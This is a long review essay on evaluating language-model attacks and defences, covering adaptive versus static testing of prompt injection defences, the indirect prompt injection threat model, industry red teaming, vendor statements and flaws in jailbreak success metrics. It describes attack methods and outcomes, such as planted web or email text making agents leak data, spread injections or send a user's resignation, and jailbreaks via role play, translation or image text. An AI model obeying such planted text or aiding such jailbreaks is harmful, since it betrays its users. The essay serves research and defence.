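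They tested the resulting model with the search from *The Attacker Moves Second*. With 800 attempts at each AgentDojo task, the search succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 78.8% against a MetaSecAlign version of the same model. Across three adaptive attacks, the highest success rate was 13.3%, compared with 94.0% against MetaSecAlign. These results support the explanation of why the older defence failed and show that adaptive tests can distinguish a better defence from a worse one. Sitawarin co-wrote this paper too, so the team knew the attack well. The main tests assume an attacker without access to the model's parameters. The model has been released, so anyone can try new attacks on it.

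OpenAI took a similar approach on a larger scale. *GPT-Red* (2026), which Milad Nasr co-wrote, describes an automated attacker trained by playing against defending models. OpenAI then used it to harden GPT-5.6. The attacker was trained less on images, long conversations and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, so the hardening may be weaker in those areas.

Other developers now routinely test adaptively, though their tests vary greatly in strength. *MINE* (2026) presents a method for removing injected passages from documents and tests it against an attacker with full knowledge of the algorithm and its settings. The attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on one set of documents and 23.2% on another. This test is much more rigorous than replaying old prompts, but it relied on a single attack design made for the purpose, whereas Nasr's team had called for attackers who spend considerable resources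 revising their approach after each failure.

Static testing also persists. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reran seven of the twelve defences on another model and again warned that a defence chosen for its static score can fail once an attacker optimises against it. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Jain, Hartmann and Li observe that most safety benchmarks still use attacks collected in advance. In their 21 scenarios, between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded on the first turn, before the attacker could learn from a response.

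Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, fear that the next generation of defences is repeating the old mistakes. These defences enforce rules in ordinary software outside the model, and most of their published results come from static benchmarks. The team tested one of them, Progent, on a small open model. It cut the average success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. The team wrote the adaptive attack by hand from a single template and describes the result as one small data point. Still, it suggests that a defence can be sound even when its published tests are weak.

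Adaptive testing is also limited by the attacker's ability, so a test with an earlier, weaker attacker can miss vulnerabilities that a stronger one would find. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had teams of AI agents share notes as they searched for injections. The 100 scenarios used harmless goals, such as adding an unrelated entry to a health log, so that a model could not pass just by recognising something dangerous. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario when three weaker Gemini models played the attacker with 150 attempts. When Argon was the attacker, resistance fell to 87%, and to 66% with up to 320 attempts. The researchers had switched off the protections that normally surround the model, so these figures do not apply to the finished product.

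The same study reports that fewer than 1% of the attacks reused from a large public competition succeed against some recent models. Because these attacks are also a fixed set, the result does not show how the same people would do if they could attack the new models directly, and human attackers may still have the advantage they had in 2025.

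## The view that security thinking returned

The twelve broken defences show that developers tested badly, not that researchers had picked an unrealistic attacker, which was the main complaint in 2018. Language model researchers have a good answer to that complaint. Jailbreak researchers stopped limiting what the attacker may submit, and prompt injection researchers went further by describing whole situations, with an application, a victim and an outsider who wants something from the victim.

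### Letting the attacker write anything

The old limit on pixel changes ensured that an altered picture of a cat still showed a cat. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that jailbreaks need no such limit, because there is no original input that the attacker must stay close to. A chatbot should never give instructions for building explosives, so it has failed if any input produces them.

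Researchers now almost always let the attacker submit any input. They study attacks such as role play, persuasion techniques that fraudsters use on people, strings of gibberish and extremely long inputs. Some also let the attacker retrain the model or remove parts of it. This would have been pointless in image research, since anyone can retrain a classifier to give wrong answers. It makes sense for language models because a person who wants forbidden instructions doesn't care whether the model stays good at anything else.

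This attacker matches the least restricted one in the 2018 taxonomy by Gilmer and colleagues. Such attackers exist, since anyone can open a chatbot and type anything.

*Position* argues that research on attacking and defending language models is making no progress, but it also presents the opposite view, under the heading "We are solving the right problem in the first place." People who hold this view agree that small perturbations were always a toy problem, but they consider it a useful one because it was hard enough to drive progress and because a model that fails even there can't be robust in the real world. Researchers could have invented similar toy problems for language models, such as jailbreaks limited to an opening phrase of fixed length, but they mostly chose not to. On this view, the problems look harder than they did ten years ago because researchers have started working on the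 real ones.

That may be true, but poor research would also produce slow progress, so slow progress can't settle the matter. The threat models that researchers wrote down are better evidence, and the best of them comes from work on prompt injection.

### An application, a victim and an outsider

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that the term "prompt injection" was coined in 2022 for a new kind of application flaw. The flaw occurs when a developer combines trusted instructions and untrusted content in one prompt, then treats the model's response as though the two had been kept separate. This is a security engineer's definition, based on a mistake in building software rather than a measure of distance.

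In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) observed that earlier work had assumed the attacker was the person typing. Researchers had shown, for example, that users could make applications built on GPT-3 abandon their task or reveal their hidden instructions. Greshake and colleagues asked what would happen if someone else wrote the instructions and the user was an innocent victim, and they named this indirect prompt injection. So prompt injection researchers did think about the security of the application from the start, but they began to consider third-party attackers a few months later.

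In their threat model, the attacker can be anyone whose writing the application may later read. Some attackers plant text on a website, in a social media post or in a public code repository, where a search may retrieve it. Others send it directly, usually by email, or trick users into pasting it in. None of these attackers needs an account with the AI company or any contact with the model.

The model then reads the text while working for somebody else. That person may have asked an ordinary question about the weather, or there may be no person present, as when an email program sorts messages automatically. The attacker can target whoever comes along or a chosen group. In one of the paper's scenarios, a government that wants to identify journalists working on a sensitive subject plants instructions on pages they are likely to visit.

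Greshake and colleagues adapted an existing list of cyber threats to describe what the victim can lose:

| Threat | What happens to the victim | What the team demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The assistant coaxes out personal details or passes on private data | Bing Chat tried to learn a user's real name |
| Fraud | The assistant recommends a scam in its own confident voice | Bing Chat promoted a fake gift card |
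| Malware | The assistant suggests a harmful link, or spreads the injection to other people's assistants | Harmful links in Bing Chat; spreading in a mock email assistant |
| Intrusion | The attacker gains lasting control of the assistant | A mock assistant reinfected itself from its own saved notes |
| Manipulated content | The user gets false or slanted summaries, or never sees certain sources | Bing Chat gave wrong summaries and politically slanted answers |
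| Loss of availability | The assistant becomes slow, unreliable or useless | Injections corrupted search queries or results |

The mock assistants ran on OpenAI's models and had tools such as search, email, an address book and a memory. The team prepared all the content in advance, and the assistants could not contact any real system. Bing Chat was a real product, a Microsoft search assistant that ran on GPT-4. To avoid exposing the public to its instructions, the team put them in web pages stored on its own computers and used a browser feature that let Bing Chat read the open page.

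Bing Chat followed the planted instructions and in most cases kept following them for the rest of the conversation. It ended the session when a user typed certain kinds of text, but obeyed the same kinds of text when they were planted in a web page. Microsoft had filtered the chat box but not the web pages, and testing the model alone would have missed this. The attack was less effective against GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. It worked in small examples, but its effect fell sharply in larger programs, and the team couldn't fully investigate why because Copilot's rules for selecting what to read were secret.

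This threat model answers most of the questions that Gilmer and colleagues had asked of image research. The attackers have reasons to attack, and they might not take an easier route, such as emailing the victim, because people may trust an answer from their search assistant more than a strange email. Greshake and colleagues also argued that the attack requires little skill or money and almost no knowledge of the model, so criminals have an economic reason to use it. They added that machine learning security researchers might have ignored this area until then.

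The evidence behind the threat model is thinner. The paper consists of demonstrations and reports no success rates, and because the team supplied the pages, it didn't test how often a real search would bring up an attacker's page. A realistic threat model also didn't guarantee realistic tests later. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025 were meant to stop this kind of attacker, but their developers had relied on weak tests.

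### Starting from the damage

Microsoft's red team attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses before others do. By October 2024, it had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 generative AI products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team works, and much of the paper reads like a reply to critics of research on adversarial images.

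For every finding, the team records the system, the actor, the methods used, the weakness that made them work and the impact. It plans operations in the reverse order, starting from damage that could plausibly happen and working back to the ways an attacker might cause it. The application therefore matters as much as the model. The same model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patient records, and a failure in the second case would be much more serious.

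Bullwinkel and colleagues also recommend trying simple attacks first. They cite the phishing study by Apruzzese and colleagues and report that in their own work, too, basic methods often did as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. One model that accepted images usually refused typed illegal requests but often complied when the request appeared as writing in an image. Handwritten jailbreaks also circulate much more widely on internet forums than the algorithmically generated ones that academics have studied closely.

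Some of the weaknesses were in ordinary code rather than in a model. One video-processing application contained an outdated component that an attacker could exploit with a malicious video file to reach the company's internal resources. Microsoft updated the component and cut it off from the network. Evtimov and colleagues had also traced many weaknesses in Microsoft's systems to ordinary code.

The team also considers users who aren't attacking the system. In one operation, it tested how a chatbot responded to users in distress. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user comes across it by accident than when somebody has worked to extract it. They say most AI safety research assumes a hostile user and misses these cases.

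The paper is one company's account of its own work, based on five selected cases. It doesn't report how many operations succeeded with simple methods or how many tried gradients. It recommends that other red teams go beyond benchmarks that test the model alone, which suggests that many hadn't. So it is good evidence of how an experienced security team approaches language models, but weaker evidence about the research field as a whole.

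### What the companies concede

Security engineers generally assume that some attacks will get through. They try to make attacks cost more than they are worth and to limit the damage from those that succeed. Since 2025, the companies that build AI agents have said much the same about prompt injection.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) concerns a browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI writes that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the company aims to keep making attacks harder. The company had just updated the browser because its own automated attacker had found a new class of injections. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

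OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) puts more weight on containment. The most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks that con artists use on people, so recognising one is about as hard as recognising a lie, and filters that scan incoming text usually fail. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked half the time in testing. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it caps the refunds in software instead of relying on the worker to spot every liar. The equivalent for an agent is a check at the point where it could do harm. If ChatGPT is about to send an outsider something it learned in a conversation, a separate check either requires the user's approval or blocks the transfer. OpenAI says that in most cases it knows of, the model refuses before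 the check is needed.

Anthropic has made similar statements. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per test environment succeeded 1.4% of the time against its browser agent. It said that even a 1% success rate would be a meaningful risk and that "No browser agent is immune to prompt injection." Its 2026 *How we contain Claude across products* states that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective". In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic says that even several layers of safeguards are no guarantee, and asks customers to think carefully about which tools and data they give an agent.

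In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) of Google calls indirect prompt injection the main new threat to every browser with an agent. 9to5Google's *Google explains Gemini in Chrome's agentic browsing security, protections* quotes the company's aim of making it "difficult and costly for attackers to cause harm". Microsoft (2025) lists limiting the impact of an attack alongside preventing and detecting it, and separate Microsoft guidance tells developers to expect some attacks to succeed. In December 2026, Mick McNeil, who runs the agent company Deliverance AI, said, "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*).

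These statements are also convenient for the companies. If nobody can fix a flaw, a product that has it looks less defective, and some of the responsibility moves to the customer. OpenAI, for example, advises people to review confirmation requests carefully. But Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of such requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Still, David C, who does not sell an agent, reached the same conclusion on technical grounds and warned buyers against any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

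David C and Microsoft's red team disagree about how useful older security problems are as a guide to prompt injection. The red team, Bullwinkel and colleagues, believe that prompt injection will be brought largely under control, as happened with the buffer overflow, a memory flaw that plagued software in the early 2000s. David C considers such comparisons dangerous. Engineers controlled buffer overflows and SQL injection (slipping database commands into a web form) by making software handle data and instructions differently. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so it makes no such distinction. David C would therefore treat the model as permanently easy to mislead and restrict what it can do. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice for the system.

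### What the attacker wants and can afford

Letting the attacker write anything removes an unrealistic restriction without adding realistic ones. Real attackers have limited money, time and patience, and they have specific goals. Besides free choice of input, Gilmer and colleagues had asked for goals drawn from real systems and for attackers who could do damage within meaningful limits.

Prompt injection research usually defines the attacker's goal clearly. As Rando and colleagues note, the attacker often wants the agent to do something specific, such as send an email without permission, and a tester can check directly whether it did.

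Jailbreak research is often vaguer. The goal is "harmful" content, which has no formal definition, and a user who asks a chatbot to repeat a harmful passage could technically succeed while gaining nothing new. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that they mostly had no practical attacker in mind. Even Microsoft's scheme allows this gap. Its case study of the model that accepted pictures lists the actor as an "adversarial user" and the impact as illegal content, but gives no detail about who this user is or what the content is for. In a second, much more specific case in the same paper, a scammer connects a jailbroken model to speech software so that it can talk to victims, who lose money or have their identities stolen.

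The stop sign objection applies to jailbreaks too, because the attacker may have an easier route. Someone who wants forbidden information might find it in a library, or retrain a freely available model until it stops refusing. Jailbreaking a commercial chatbot matters for security if it provides something these routes don't, such as a more capable model or much less work. A paper that reports only how many refusals its attack overcame can't show that the attack has such an advantage.

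The attacker's budget is missing more often than the attacker's goal. Microsoft's scheme has no entry for what the attacker can spend, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the purpose of security is to push the cost of an attack above its value to the attacker. OpenAI's post of December 2025 discusses raising the cost of attacks, and Greshake and colleagues called their attack cheap, but neither gives a figure. Yet the budget can change the result greatly. On one benchmark for agents, Anthropic reports that prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. An attacker who can email thousands of people has many attempts, but one who needs a particular executive's AI assistant to misbehave without anybody noticing may have only one.

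These examples show that even careful jailbreak papers sometimes leave out the attacker's goal or budget, but estimating how often this happens would require a count like the one Apruzzese and colleagues made of earlier security papers.

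## The view that the field gave up problems it could measure

Letting attackers write anything made the research more realistic, but it also removed what had made results on images comparable. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the field is now worse off than before. Three of them were at ETH Zurich, and the fourth was Nicholas Carlini. They first posted the paper in February 2025, and ICML 2026 accepted it under the title *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

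Image researchers had a clear goal, a simple attacker and an obvious metric, but after a decade they still had largely not solved even robustness to small pixel changes. Rando and colleagues think language model researchers have taken on problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate, and they warn that another decade of work may not produce meaningful progress. The new title goes further than that warning, because a field may make progress that it can't measure.

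### What the size limit did for images

An attack on an image classifier f succeeds when the attacker finds an input x′ for which

f(x′) ≠ y(x′)

where y(x′) is the correct label for the altered image. That label depends on the image. If the attacker replaces a cat with a dog and the model answers "dog", the model is right. Scoring an attack therefore requires knowing what the altered image shows, and a small enough limit on the change settled this, because the original label still applied.

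A jailbreak succeeds when

f(x′) ∈ H

where H is the set of outputs that the model should never produce. Instructions for building explosives belong in H whether the request was plain, disguised as fiction or padded with gibberish. A limit on the input would exclude some of these attacks without making it any easier to tell whether one had worked, because the uncertainty is now about H. This is why the norm bound has no natural counterpart for jailbreaks.

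But the limit also had two benefits that jailbreak researchers lost. It let researchers compare defences, and it gave defenders a definite set of attacks to search, train against and sometimes prove theorems about.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) shows what a formal definition has to supply instead:

robustness of f = 1 − the highest value of Risk(a, f), over all admissible attacks a

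For images, an attack is admissible if it changes the image by no more than a bound ε, and the risk is the error rate. For a chatbot, researchers have to decide which attacks are admissible and how to measure the risk, and teams that decide differently can't compare their results.

This explanation fits prompt injection less well. An agent that sends an email may be doing what its user asked or following instructions on a stranger's web page, so the correct action does depend on the input. The user's request also roughly indicates that action. SecPO relies on this by using the model's answer to a clean input as the training target. Prompt injection therefore has something like the label that an altered image keeps from the original, even though the attacker can write anything.

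### Three ways the work became harder

Jailbreak researchers can't define H formally. In early papers, they searched each response for stock refusals such as "I'm sorry" and counted an attack as successful if they found none. In later papers, they mostly used a judge model to decide. They also lack an agreed standard for which inputs count as valid or new attacks.

Rando and colleagues say success is hard to define for prompt injection too, but their argument is much weaker there because the attacker usually wants one specific action.

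Strong attacks are harder to find in jailbreak and prompt injection research than in adversarial example research, partly because gradient searches work badly on text. Because no formula measures how harmful a response is, automated jailbreak searches have to use a substitute, often the probability that the response opens by agreeing to help. The methods that work well, such as role play or persuasion over several turns, are hard to turn into something a program can optimise. In prompt injection, the agent may call several tools before it acts, and researchers often can't see the intermediate outputs that would help them improve the attack.

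Weak attacks also make defences harder to build, because adversarial training needs a strong attack to train against. Image researchers also had certified defences, which come with a proof that no change within the limit can alter the label. Language model developers mostly train on known attacks, disturb the model's internal representations during training, add filters or randomly alter the input. Rando and colleagues argue that none of these methods gives a level of security that anyone can formally state and check, and they see little hope of principled defences.

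That is too pessimistic about prompt injection. A rule in ordinary software, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, can limit what an agent does without anyone having to predict what an attacker will write.

The same lack of definitions affects evaluation. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes that judge models do not reliably measure robustness. Defences also have to keep a model useful, since a chatbot could be perfectly safe by refusing every request. Usefulness is harder to measure for a chatbot, which people use for an open-ended range of tasks, than for an image classifier, which has one task and one accuracy figure.

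Companies also make this harder by changing their models without notice. When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer often adds a filter or trains the model against that particular attack. This protects users, but if the attack fails for a second team a month later, that team can't tell whether the first team overstated its result or the system changed.

Prompt injection tests need a realistic environment with tools, documents and tasks, which takes a lot of work to build and is usually simulated. In early 2025, few open models could use tools well enough to test. That shortage has since eased, and several 2026 prompt injection studies used open models.

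### Security or science

Rando and colleagues recognise two good reasons for this research: to study real vulnerabilities and to advance scientific understanding. As a first remedy, they want each paper to state which one applies and reviewers to judge it on that basis.

A paper about a real vulnerability can use a loose definition if the possible harm is clear and immediate. It was worth showing that people could get chatbots to produce harmful content, even though nobody could say exactly how harmful it was. A scientific paper should instead study a narrow, formal sub-problem, as image researchers did with norm-bounded perturbations. Researchers can then measure progress, compare methods and build on each other's results. According to this view, if they can't solve these limited problems, they have little hope of solving vaguer ones.

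There is good reason to treat attack papers and defence papers differently. One convincing example can prove a vulnerability, but claiming that a defence works requires defining which attacks count and what failure means.

Javier Rando narrowed the security category further in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), a post on the ICLR conference blog. He compares jailbreak research to the competition for higher accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. He thinks too many papers vary a known method, such as role play, and report a success rate a few points higher. Researchers still test defences with the original gradient search from 2023 rather than its slightly improved successors, which suggests that they learned little from the improvements.

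Rando considers research on buffer overflows a better example. After the first well-known account of how to exploit them, the important work found fundamentally new kinds of exploitation or ways to prevent them, and academics didn't write hundreds of papers on further variants. He thinks a jailbreak paper should similarly break something whose developers claim it is robust, or examine a new kind of system. Some of his colleagues answered that even incremental work brings people into the field and builds up knowledge. In the ICLR post he largely agrees, but thinks those people could usually learn more from other problems.

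*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* appeared in the same month as the paper by Rando's team and reached a similar conclusion. Lead author Leo Schwinn and his colleagues blame the failures of image research on badly chosen objectives, which led researchers to pursue better scores and neglect rigorous, standardised testing.

Schwinn's team recommends that researchers divide the problem into parts they can measure and use substitute goals that a simple program can check, such as whether a model outputs a slur or reveals a hidden key. It also recommends that they work on open models, which outsiders can keep unchanged, and share leaderboards. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) offers a common software toolbox for this research. Qi and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, give similar advice about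 models that anyone can download. They found that tests of these safeguards easily mislead people about how durable they are, and recommend limiting claims to well-defined and rigorously examined threat models.

Leaderboards reward the small improvements in score that Rando complains about. They would also bring back static testing if they ranked defences against a fixed list of attacks. To avoid that, a leaderboard would have to accept new attacks on the defences it lists and lower a defence's score when one succeeds.

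### A narrow problem in practice

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) had already used a problem of this kind, in which a model must never output the word "purple". A defence can fail because its definition of harm is wrong or because it doesn't enforce the definition. In this problem the definition is perfect, so any failure must come from enforcement.

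The team trained three small open models to avoid the word, and they avoided it in every answer to the test questions. A gradient search then found strings that cut this rate to 3.5% at most when added to the questions. Next, the team trained the models further with ten such strings and tested them on other strings optimised before this extra training. Finally, it ran the search again on the retrained models. The figures below are the share of answers in which each retrained model avoided the word.

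| Model | Ordinary questions | New strings, optimised before retraining | Strings optimised against the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 100% | 100% | 8.7% |
| Vicuna | 99.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-2-chat | 100% | 100% | 7.7% |

The search succeeded against Llama-2-chat only after the team removed the formatting that normally surrounds a conversation. Three defences that check or alter the input also failed. One rewrote each question before the model saw it. Its success rate was nearly 100% against the standard attack, but fell to between 10% and 38% once the attack took the rewriting into account.

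These results support the case for narrow problems. The team needed no judge model because nobody can dispute whether an answer contains "purple". The experiment also separated failures to define the rule from failures to enforce it, which ordinary jailbreak tests mix together. If training can't reliably enforce a ban on one word, the vagueness of "harmful" can't explain all of its failures on harmful content.

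The problem also has a trivial solution, which is a short program that blocks any answer containing the word. No attack on the model can get past it. The program is of little use against real jailbreaks because nobody can write a list of forbidden words that captures H, as Kim and colleagues recognised. They called for better definitions as well as better enforcement, which they would have had no reason to do if they cared only about the score.

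### Objections

The most interesting objection that Rando and colleagues discuss is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images. An image classifier must never label a cat "guacamole", but it still has to use that label for pictures of guacamole, whereas a chatbot never has to explain how to build explosives. Some researchers therefore look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that precedes harmful output, and try to block it whenever it appears.

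They reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. Researchers also once hoped to detect adversarial images from a network's internal activity, but new attacks defeated those detectors. Later work has found failures in the similar detectors built for language models.

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the objection fairly directly in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*. They tried to stop models from giving just one kind of help, instructions for building a bomb, and counted a failure only when the instructions were detailed and went well beyond Wikipedia. Every defence they tested, including the safety training of leading models, further training on 3,725 known attacks, and five separate filters, failed against at least one kind of attack. Their own filter did better. In a public challenge,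 participants found six successful attacks in more than 3,000 attempts, and the team used these to improve the filter. The improved version missed just one of 321 existing jailbreaks, but that one worked consistently, so an attacker could have kept reusing it.

The test, which used 2024 models, shows that narrowing the topic left most of the difficulty in place, though not that narrow bans are impossible. The researchers still had to judge responses by hand, because even a single forbidden topic was too vague for an automatic test, and any program good enough to score the attacks could have served as the filter.

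Another objection is that companies don't need a robust model if several layers of safeguards make failure unlikely enough. Rando and colleagues accept that layers protect users, but they worry that the layers, and the secrecy around them, keep outsiders from running rigorous adaptive tests. They point to earlier cases in computer security in which restrictions on researchers led to serious breaches. Their reply concerns how much outsiders can know about users' safety. It is a good argument for giving researchers access, but it doesn't show that layered systems are weak.

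The last objection is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of ordinary attacks, but say that resistance to the worst attack has barely improved and that most models still produce harmful content under attack. As models become more capable, a rare successful attack matters more. In the ICLR post, Rando attributes most of the practical improvement to closed systems with many components, which are harder to attack partly because outsiders can't see inside them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that red teaming depends on the testers' skill, often lacks rigour and regularly misses failures before release. A company's failure to find a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

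For prompt injection, however, the reply is out of date. SecPO held up far better than MetaSecAlign against the same adaptive attack, on tasks where a program can check what the agent did. This doesn't establish the worst case, because a stronger attack may succeed more often. But it is measurable progress against an attacker who can write anything, and the title of the 2026 paper understates it. Comparable evidence for jailbreaks is harder to get because researchers first have to agree on what counts as harm.

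### The same narrow problem, blamed and praised

Rando and colleagues recommend studying problems like norm-bounded perturbations, which Gilmer and colleagues criticised in 2018 as abstract games with little connection to security. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Gilmer and colleagues were criticising papers that claimed to make systems secure. Both groups would have accepted a norm-bounded paper that made no security claim.

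They disagree more about the value of solving the narrow problem. Rando and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient for general robustness, and cite the 2018 paper in support. It is necessary if the attacker can submit any input, because that includes a slightly altered image. But Gilmer and colleagues wrote that, without certainty about what attackers can do, increasing robustness "has no clear relationship to security".

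The case for narrow problems also depends on the hope that their solutions will carry over to harder ones, so a statement of purpose doesn't settle the matter. Gilmer and colleagues reported that this hadn't happened with images, where the best defences essentially trained the model on the score used to evaluate it. The filter for "purple" even more obviously fails to carry over.

Narrow problems are much more useful for showing that a defence fails than for showing that it works. If a method can't keep a model from saying "purple", there is no reason to trust it to keep the model from explaining how to make a weapon. If the method passes this easy test, its developers still have to test it against a realistic attacker before they can call it a security measure, and describing the work on the narrow problem as "science" doesn't oblige anyone to run that second test.

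## What an attack success rate measures

Image researchers spent years trying to improve robust accuracy, which was precisely defined but had little connection to what real attackers did. Jailbreak researchers mostly compete on the attack success rate. A successful jailbreak is closer to real harm than a mislabelled photograph, but the attack success rate is much less well defined than robust accuracy, and researchers can raise or lower it a great deal without changing the model or the attack.

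### From request to score

A jailbreak benchmark starts with a list of requests that a model should refuse. A tester applies one or more attacks to each request, for example by translating it or wrapping it in a story, and sends the result to the target, the model under test. A judge then decides whether each response counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. Finally, the tester turns these decisions into a score. If the tester collects up to K responses to each request, the usual score is

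attack success rate = average over the requests of 1[the judge accepts at least one of the K responses]

where the bracket again counts 1 for yes and 0 for no. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the name is misleading, because this is the share of requests that succeed and not the share of attacks. Suppose a tester sends 50 requests four times each, and the judge accepts 20 of the 200 responses. If the 20 successes belong to 20 different requests, the attack success rate is 40%. If they all belong to the same five requests, it is 10%.

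### What the 2024 benchmarks fixed

Three benchmarks released in 2024 tried to make results comparable, and each concentrated on a different part of the process.

HarmBench standardised how attacks are compared. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) counts 510 harmful behaviours and 18 attack methods in it. A specially trained classifier labels each attempt as a success or failure. HarmBench assumes an attacker who wants harmful content and mostly uses ready-made software. Some of the methods, such as gradient search, need white-box access, while others only send prompts.

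JailbreakBench standardised experimental conditions by supplying a fixed set of requests, common settings, a language model as judge and a set of standard threat models. The attacker's access depended on which threat model a researcher chose. The benchmark also required researchers who submitted an attack to publish their prompts.

StrongREJECT standardised the judge and argued that in many reported jailbreaks the model had stopped refusing but said nothing useful. It assumes the attacker wants a helpful answer, so its score depends on whether the response refuses (r = 1 if it does and 0 if not), how specific it is (s, from 1 to 5) and how convincing it is (c, from 1 to 5).

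score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal and a response that doesn't refuse but is as vague and unconvincing as possible both score 0. A response with s = 4 and c = 3 scores 0.625.

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues asked for attackers to be described as particular people with a reason to attack a particular system. None of the three attackers fits that description. StrongREJECT comes closest, since it at least considers what the attacker would get.

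### When only the judge changes

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3, using the same 50 harmful requests, and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching, the usual method in early jailbreak papers, counted any response without a stock refusal as a successful attack. A trained classifier gave each response a risk score. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, applied StrongREJECT's criteria. The figures below are averages over the three target models.

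| Type of attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Repeated rephrasing by another model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target itself | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Gradient search | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Genetic search | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
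| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Sample dialogues | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

Translation ranked first under two procedures and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's final responses to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

Keyword matching usually gave the highest scores, but it scored sample dialogues slightly lower than the StrongREJECT criteria did, perhaps because a response can contain an apology and still answer the request. The classifier scored most attacks lower than the StrongREJECT criteria did, but it scored translation much higher. Nguyen and colleagues don't call any of the three procedures correct, because that would take independent human labels for individual responses, which they didn't have.

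The strictest-looking column uses Qwen3-30B to apply StrongREJECT's criteria, but StrongREJECT tested those criteria with a different model as judge, so its accuracy checks don't cover Qwen3-30B. Qwen3-30B also helped construct two of the attacks, including persuasion, for which it wrote the prompts. Persuasion ranked seventh of eight by keyword matching but first when Qwen3-30B was the judge. That judgment may well have been right, but using different models to construct and judge the attacks could rule out bias. Nguyen and colleagues also ran the full experiment only once and make no claim about statistical significance.

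### Why sharing a judge isn't enough

If every team used the same judge, its mistakes might seem to cancel out. Chouldechova and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, show why they may not. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and u the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the judge reports

reported rate = t × α + u × (1 − α)

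In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. For model A, the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, so the reported rate is 46%. For model B, the two figures are 90% and 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. Model B looks less safe, although the only difference is the kind of mistake the judge makes. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this.

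Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that such differences occur in practice. Two kinds of judge frequently mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for successful attacks, but they rarely made this mistake with other models. HarmBench found that reported success rates changed with response length. Attacks that add strings of gibberish may confuse the target into producing nonsense, which some judges count as a success. Researchers would need to check the judge separately for each model and each attack, but they rarely do.

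The requests can be faulty too. One large evaluation used 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' policies, and between 31% and 52% succeeded without any attack, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the list included questions such as how adult content creators manage their online presence. They judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven and would not break it in two. For two OpenAI models, the evaluation had reported its highest success rate, over 80%, in that category.

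### One response against 392

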